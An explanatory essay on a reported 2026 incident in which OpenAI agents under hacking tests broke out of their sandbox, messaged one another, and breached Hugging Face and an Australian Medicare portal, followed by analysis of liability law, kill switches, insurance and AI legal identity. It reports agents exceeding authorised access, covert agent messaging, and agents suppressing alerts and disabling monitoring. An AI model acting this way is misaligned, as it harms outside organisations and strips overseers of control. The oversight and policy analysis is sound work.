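Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned what its agents had done in July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. If the second account is right, OpenAI's monitoring might not have caught the attack at all.

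### The missed chances to stop the agents

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On July 5, after an internal service failed, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its staff repaired the faults they knew about and resumed the hacking tests. The leaders of that response didn't know the messages existed. They had the authority to keep the tests off, but another team had the information.

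OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. The company used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI later ran the software on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had left off other protections as well. In later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when the company used the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Removing such restraints can be reasonable, because a company needs to know what its models can do at their most dangerous. But that hardly explains why nobody was watching, since monitoring a test doesn't stop it from measuring a model's abilities.

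On July 16, Hugging Face publicly described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The notice gave OpenAI another chance to connect the attack to its own hacking tests, which it had been running with such agents that same week. OpenAI took four more days to make the connection, and for part of that time its agents were still extending their access to OpenAI's own systems.

The delays in the Medicare case came mostly after the harm. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12 and told Australia 29 days later, in an email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. It spent the time between "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department behind Robodebt, first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Prime Minister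 Anthony Albanese's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

### What the victims lost and what they got

The attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI adds that its agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. In Australia, the agent saw aggregate statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and the responsible minister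 asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

Both victims got notice and technical help. OpenAI's August account also describes delayed training, new safeguards and a long investigation, but does not mention any payment to Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

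The public got an unusually detailed explanation, though OpenAI controlled much of it. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period covers most of what the agents did but leaves out the warnings in May, the response on July 5 and the alert on July 19, which involved most of the human decisions.

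In August, 31 members of Congress asked OpenAI for the internal logs, but the company didn't hand them over, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Accountability in Bovens' sense requires a forum that can ask its own questions, and OpenAI was still choosing which questions to answer. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company had agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, "deep access" to its models and internal systems.

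### Why hacking laws fit badly

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so someone who tells an agent to break into anything it can find would be guilty whichever computer it broke into. The main offences in the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also require somebody to access a computer intentionally and without permission, even where the offence covers accidental damage.

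OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack practice targets, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. That is different from intending to break into Hugging Face. The agents can't supply the missing intent, because the law doesn't recognise them as persons. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning. If a human hacker had written that, it would be close to a confession, but coming from an agent it is mainly evidence of what a monitor could have detected.

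In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling such models "rogue" because people directed them to the task and gave them the access. Her objection supports Hilbert's view that responsibility lies with whoever chose the objective. It doesn't solve the prosecutor's problem, since a person can choose an objective without intending the crime that follows from it.

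The case would change if an employee had realised that the agents were inside Hugging Face and left them running. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this happened. The warning signs its team saw in May, weeks before the attack, were of improper internet access. Australia's Criminal Code gives prosecutors a broader way to establish intention, because a court can attribute it to a company whose corporate culture tolerated or led to the offence. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have committed the prohibited act, and a court probably would not count software as an agent in that sense.

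Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. An Australian task force is examining whether the Medicare breach was a crime, whether to refer it to the police, and whether existing law is suited to AI. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The legislation could, for instance, make it an offence to run an agent recklessly, but Parliament would then have to specify which precautions a careful company takes.

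### Whether negligence would reach it

A negligence claim doesn't require anyone to have intended the access. A claim by Hugging Face would depend mainly on whether OpenAI was careless and whether the law allows compensation for this kind of loss.

The evidence of carelessness looks strong. A company that measures how well its agents hack can foresee that they might hack the wrong thing, even if, as OpenAI could argue, it had tested the sandbox and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. In California, AB 316 would also prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reaches a broadly similar result for England. OpenAI's own finding about the monitor would go a long way towards helping the claimant prove causation.

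The hardest part of a negligence claim would be the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered. Most of it was probably money spent investigating and repairing the breach, and courts in both England and the United States are generally reluctant to let a victim recover purely financial losses from a stranger. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims on that ground from businesses that had lost customers because of a large gas leak. A lawyer might argue that the loss wasn't purely financial because the agents damaged Hugging Face's property by altering its systems, but that argument could easily fail.

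The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but they have to prove a violation of the Act. That requires intent, and nobody intended these intrusions. The Act also expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Negligence law doesn't require intent, but it tends to exclude this kind of financial loss. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but whether victims could recover financial loss would probably still be disputed.

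### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI on two grounds that avoid most of these difficulties. The first is unfair competition. The state says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

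It also says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state could count violations differently, for example by the number of people it says the company misled. Either way, the court-ordered changes probably matter more than the penalties, and none of the remedies is designed to repay Hugging Face.

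OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be true, but it is a weak defence to a claim about what OpenAI told the public. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

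### Whether OpenAI had to report the incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

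Most of the definition requires severe harm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm at Hugging Face and Medicare was far below those thresholds.

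Another category in the Act might fit the July attack. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The category excludes tests designed to produce such behaviour, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not escape, so the exclusion might not apply. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited flaws in its systems without deceiving anyone, and a court would have to decide whether that distinction matters.

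Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no fixed deadline. Fortune (2026) gives deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases, which match those in an accompanying voluntary code of practice. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying some test data and credentials may not qualify.

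The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the exemption might not cover everything that happened. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

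Neither law would have helped Australia much, because the reports go to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, not to the victim. A duty to notify victims within 15 days of discovery would have required OpenAI to write to Australia by August 27, two weeks before it did. That duty wouldn't have shortened the 54 days it took OpenAI to notice the intrusion.

### What a 35-second halt can do

In September an OpenAI research model found a way to reach an outside chatbot during training. Monitoring raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

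In November it announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
3. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a halt, the software refuses, and the job gets no more output after 35 seconds at most.
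4. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job stops getting output.

The halt doesn't depend on the job responding to a shutdown command, which is an advantage over the usual stop button when the agents may have tampered with the system they run on.

But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That averages about three a minute over four days, which gives a rough idea of how many more actions a given delay would have allowed.

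| Delay | Length | Actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room, once someone orders a halt | 35 seconds | About 2 |
| OpenAI's limit for staff to show that a severe alert is false or pause the activity | 30 minutes | About 90 |
| The September run, from alert to manual stop | 2.5 hours | About 450 |
| From the start of the July attack to OpenAI's alert | 10 days | All 17,600 |

A halt on the first day would have prevented most of the damage at Hugging Face. It would have been useless in the Medicare case, where the agent finished within an hour or so and OpenAI noticed almost eight weeks later. It would also have been too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

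Stopping the model doesn't undo what it has already done, either. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running without the model. Stolen credentials also still work until their owner cancels them. OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms there have been. The monitors that trigger a halt can also fail. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used by its own staff had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

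When an agent can do harm in seconds, the useful human decisions are the ones made before it starts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These limits loosen at each stage because an agent that can't reach the internet or a company's own systems isn't much use. Once staff are using a model, OpenAI's employees can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

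OpenAI wants its monitors to eventually stop agents in severe cases without waiting for a person. That seems right for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and the job can usually be restarted. It is harder to justify when an agent is processing a customer's payments or updating a hospital's records, because an abrupt stop could itself cause harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers of very powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would need to specify who must shut them down, and how quickly. In September, OpenAI could have stopped the run at any point during those two and a half hours, but its staff weren't sure whether they should.

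## Proposals for harm where no one is at fault: strict liability, insurance and legal identity

A court could well find that OpenAI was careless over the Hugging Face attack. But if everyone took proper care and the triage tool still missed Ruth's heart attack, fault law would probably leave her without compensation. Reformers have suggested making developers pay even when they aren't at fault, spreading the cost through insurance or a fund, or giving AI agents a legal identity and assets of their own. American senators have also proposed new liability laws, but under their main bill on AI agents, liability still depends on fault.

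### Strict liability for dangerous activities

In the 1860s an English mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through disused mine shafts underneath and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless and did not know about the shafts, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, someone who makes unusual use of land by keeping something there that is likely to do damage if it escapes is liable for that damage, even if they were not careless.

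American courts developed this into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the usual modern test, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not "of common usage". Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions. Driving kills far more people but doesn't meet the second, because nearly everyone does it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category as blasting and keeping a pet tiger.

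The best argument for strict liability is that it affects how often a company does something risky. In negligence cases, courts ask whether the company was careful, but seldom whether the activity was worth doing. Suppose a lab gains $50,000 from each test of a hacking agent, and each test causes outsiders $80,000 of damage on average despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence the lab owes nothing and keeps testing. Under strict liability it pays for the damage and loses $30,000 a test, so it has to make the tests safer or stop.

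Strict liability therefore rewards people who refuse to approve a dangerous system or halt one in time. An overseer who approves everything does not protect the company from liability, because a careful-looking procedure is no defence.

Whether frontier AI passes the common-usage test depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is now ordinary, but only a few companies train the most powerful models. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because some American courts have applied strict liability to storing large amounts of petrol near homes, even though petrol is in common use.

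The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of financial loss or stolen data. The English rule is narrower still, because it applies only when something dangerous escapes from the defendant's land. The House of Lords said in 2003 that the rule doesn't cover personal injury, so it wouldn't help Ruth.

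A legislature could remove these obstacles. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. The threshold for catastrophic harm is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and capable of such harm. Each developer in the chain would be liable to victims for the full amount. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, and could not pass its liability to customers by contract.

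The threshold produces odd results. Ruth could presumably claim if the model behind her triage tool seriously injured 500 patients within a year, but no patient could if it injured 499. A threshold based on computing power may also miss a dangerous model that its developer trained efficiently. The Institute for Law & AI recommends defining the liability by the type of harm instead. Developers and some deployers would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reason it gives is that attackers often have too little money to compensate their victims.

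Strict liability can also deter too much. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does, but collects only part of the benefit, may withhold a medical tool that would save more people than it harmed.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Strict liability deters harm only if victims can find the company and prove that its system hurt them. Suppose an agent does $10 million of harm, and there is a 25% chance that a court will hold its developer liable. If damages equal the harm, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million. It would save money by not buying a $4 million safeguard that was certain to prevent the harm.

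Economists have a standard solution, which is to divide the harm by the probability of being held liable:

damages = harm ÷ probability = $10 million ÷ 0.25 = $40 million

The developer now expects to pay 25% of $40 million, or $10 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. The extra $30 million makes up for the three in four cases in which the developer would pay nothing.

The formula fails when the developer can't pay what it requires. The table assumes a developer with $1 billion in assets and no insurance.

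| Harm | Damages under the formula | What the developer can pay | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $40 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $250 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | 100% |
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | 25% |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $1 billion | $250 million | 2.5% |

Deterrence starts to weaken when the harm reaches $250 million, well before the harm exceeds the developer's assets, because the formula multiplies the harm by four. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies the same two limits to a company's promise to pay if its work fails. The amount promised must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure, and no more than the capital a claimant can reach.

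Beyond that limit, the threat of damages gives the developer no reason to prevent greater harm. In his Noema essay, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and use up its insurance, so killing two million would cost it nothing more.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil wants courts to make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller accident shows that the company had been taking that risk. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough people honestly, and deceives or coerces some into taking part. Several of them fall ill and sue. Nobody told the system to deceive or coerce people, and its behaviour suggests that the developer had misjudged what it might do in other situations.

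Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates each claimant's punitive damages as follows:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm for which no court could make the company pay. C<sub>P</sub> is this claimant's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total for all claimants. The last fraction compares her injury with the average one, and it is high if the precautions that would have protected her would also have greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe.

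Weil supposes that the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, extinction costs $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. Suppose all the patients' injuries come to $40 million and one patient's to $2 million, or 5%. If preventing injuries like hers would have reduced the risk of extinction by an average amount, she gets $4 billion in punitive damages. If it would have reduced the risk by only half that amount, she gets $2 billion.

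The idea is attractive because it makes a company pay for a risk that existing law largely ignores, but courts would struggle with it. American punitive damages normally require serious misconduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, while here they are 2,000 times the compensation. Few companies could pay $80 billion, so the formula runs into the same limit as before unless the risk is extremely small. Weil would therefore also require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

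Somebody also has to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate how likely a model is to be able to cause each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it is to do so if it can. Juries would then hear from experts, and should judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model, not by what happened later. That is sensible, but experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, and so would the damages.

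The proposal rewards engineers who treat a small accident as evidence of a deeper fault, but it also rewards a company for preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while ignoring the larger danger. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and relies on the last fraction in his formula to reduce the problem. He also accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly for a catastrophe if no smaller accident is likely to come first. His approach would need a separate duty to report incidents, since companies would otherwise have a strong reason to hide near misses.

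### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Insurance makes more money available than a single company has. American nuclear power shows how much cover a government can require. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large nuclear site must carry private insurance, set at $500 million since 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any loss above that. If regulators classify a release of radiation as extraordinary, the operator can't defend itself by showing that it was careful.

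Regulators never put the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in that class, but insurers still gave evacuated families money for living expenses without waiting for proof of fault. The shared layer also gives reactor owners a reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant can cost them all money. A similar pool for frontier AI might encourage developers to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models.

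The American vaccine injury programme replaces most lawsuits with a fund. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. An injured person claims against the government and doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists certain injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If the claimant's injury fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The programme covers medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. People whose injuries aren't in the table have to prove causation, which can take years.

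*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that the programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and considers similar schemes for AI agents. A scheme for triage tools could list heart attacks that a tool rated as non-urgent and that were treated more than an hour late as a result. Ruth would then need her hospital record instead of three expert witnesses. She might receive less than a court would award, but she would be paid even if nobody had been careless.

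#### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers aren't eager to take on the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. In Bauer's analysis, such exclusions mean that an AI provider can credibly promise its customers only what its own capital can cover. Specialist firms have begun to sell cover for AI, though. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment. The policy would not cover a single wrong answer from a chatbot that was working as well as expected, which may be all that happened to Jake Moffatt.

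Insurers set premiums from past claims, but there are hardly any for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimated losses with documented rules because no histories of settled claims existed. Haykel suggests that the government collect incident reports, and that insurers or funds start with narrow cases, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents.

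Losses that happen together are hard to insure, even with more data. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The expected total is $1 million. If the failures are independent, the actual total will rarely exceed $2 million. But if all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update breaks it everywhere, the expected total is still $1 million, but a faulty update would cost the insurer $100 million. Signing up more customers who use the same model increases that potential loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurance against such failures needs limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support.

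They also argue that nobody can sensibly insure a general-purpose agent as such, because the same action may be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. They propose insuring an agent for a defined job with limited permissions instead. In their simulation, setting prices by customer, task and the agent's recorded actions cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. With a flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial companies received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The customers were invented, so the results show that the method can work in principle, not what a real policy would cost.

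#### Whether insurance makes people careless

A company has less reason to prevent harm if it knows somebody else will pay for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. A fund with a flat levy is especially prone to this, since careless developers contribute at the same rate as careful ones. If joining is voluntary, careful developers may also leave to avoid subsidising the rest.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the company pay the first part of each loss, charging more for risky uses and inspecting how the company works. They can also require human review where it is worth the cost. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database worth $200,000, one such deletion in 100 is a mistake, and a reviewer would catch half the mistakes. A review then saves $1,000 on average, so an insurer should require it if it costs $50, but should not require a $50 review of every file the agent reads.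 When Xu and colleagues applied this kind of rule to 1,000 real records of coding agents, the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses fell by 72%.

This is the most useful thing insurance could do for human oversight, because it would put people where their attention matters and pay for their time through lower premiums. A rule like this might have saved PocketOS's database. But it depends on the insurer checking. Bauer points out that insurance cover gives no information about a customer's safety if the insurer doesn't monitor that customer.

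A fund does less to encourage supervision, but it does more to encourage repair, because hospital staff could help Ruth fill in the claim form without admitting that anyone had done wrong. To keep some deterrence, the fund could pay her first and then recover the money from any company that had been careless. The American oil spill fund works this way, and Britain's rule for self-driving cars gives the insurer a similar role.

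### Legal identity for AI agents

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The same resolution mentioned compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. More than 150 experts objected to electronic personhood in an open letter the next year, saying it exaggerated what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

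Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that debates about AI personhood often confuse two kinds of legal personhood. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, but it makes companies persons because this is a convenient way to arrange rights and debts. Giving an AI agent the kind of personhood companies have wouldn't imply that it has feelings or deserves to vote.

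In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a status of the second kind. They imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which work with AI agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection. Before a court can decide who is liable, it has to work out which AI did what and for whom.

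Their answer is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp:

1. An identifiable human owner sets up the A-corp, which appears in a public registry. It can own property, make contracts and be sued.
2. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI that manages the A-corp.
3. The manager can delegate limited powers to other AIs, for example permission to spend up to $500.
4. An action counts legally as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.
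5. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its own assets. The owner may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the AIs as well as the owners. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp that loses them in a lawsuit will be less able to pursue its goals. Its managers therefore have a reason to obey the law and to check the agents they delegate to, even if they don't care about the law for its own sake. A-corps that delegate badly will run out of money and disappear. This reasoning assumes that agents have stable goals and plan far enough ahead to care about being sued, which isn't obvious for agents that exist for an hour.

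#### Whether an A-corp helps victims

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case that shows what an A-corp would change. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

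It would have helped if the agent had worked for an A-corp, because the organisers could have looked up its owner and perhaps checked its spending limit before they agreed to anything. But if the A-corp had held only 5,000 francs, they could have recovered no more than that from it. To get the rest, they would have had to show that the owner, who was asleep at the time, could reasonably have stopped the deal.

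Owners have long used ordinary companies in this way. In 1966 New York's highest court heard the case of a pedestrian badly injured by a cab, whose owner had allegedly split his taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that thin funding alone did not entitle the pedestrian to sue the owner personally. An AI company could set up thousands of A-corps far more cheaply, and put its riskiest work in the ones with the least money.

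The certificate also helps less with hacking than with contracts, because an agent has to show it to buy something but not to break into a computer. The victim of an intrusion might still not know whom to sue unless the law made computing providers and banks refuse to serve unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough and discuss legal mandates. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a milder version, a federal registry of trusted agents. These agents would have to act rather like fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put a client's interests first.

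An A-corp would help victims find an AI's owner but could easily make it harder to collect compensation from that owner. Requiring a minimum level of assets or insurance would help, as would keeping the owner and developer liable for any shortfall. But most of the protection for victims would then come from the insurance and the owner's liability, and the A-corp would mainly serve to identify the owner.

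The proposal encourages people to set precise limits on an agent before it starts, but it may discourage them from supervising it afterwards. An owner who watches an agent closely can prevent harm more easily than one who chooses not to know what it is doing, and is therefore easier to blame. A court could correct this by treating the decision not to watch as unreasonable.

### What American senators have proposed

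A Senate subcommittee considered who should pay for harm caused by "rogue" AI agents at a hearing on September 30, 2026. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), which sounds like strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers and warned that hacking laws may fail because prosecutors have to prove intent.

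The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a more cautious bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main provisions. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage through hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

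The bill would fill much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because liability would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, not on what its staff intended. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however much harm its agent did. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a patient like Ruth.

Two other Senate bills deal with harm more generally, and they pull in opposite directions.

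| Proposal | Who would pay | Does it require fault? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Yes | Announced October 1, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | AI companies, through a federal right to bring product liability claims | Depends on the claim | Introduced in September 2025 |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Mostly the doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals who use AI | Developers who publish enough about their systems are immune unless reckless or fraudulent | Introduced in 2025 |
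| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers, for catastrophic harm | No | Model text, July 2026 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* explains that the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. An American in Ruth's position could then sue the vendor over a defect without having to argue that software is a product. Under the RISE Act, she would probably have to sue her doctor. Haykel notes that the developer would get immunity by disclosing its system's limits and known failures. The disclosure would help a doctor who had time to study it, but the Act would come close to creating a moral crumple zone.

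The Hawley-Murphy bill would mainly reward safeguards that people set up before an agent starts work. That suits agents because their speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, according to hearing testimony by Chris Painter, the president of METR, reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The words "had reason to know" should make it a poor strategy for a company to avoid testing whether its agent can hack so that it could plead ignorance. Murphy also wants executives to face prison, which might make them listen when an engineer asks for a halt.

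One large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A small company might therefore be liable under the new law for an agent whose safeguards it couldn't inspect, and have no claim against the provider that built it. The Future of Life Institute's text exempts deployers and cancels such terms, but only for catastrophic harm.

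Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. President Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and the day before the hearing he announced one by AI executives, which he called "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could stop being morally bound. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, had already objected that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill, on testing advanced AI before release, would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI.

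As of November 9, Congress had passed no law on liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and senators will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
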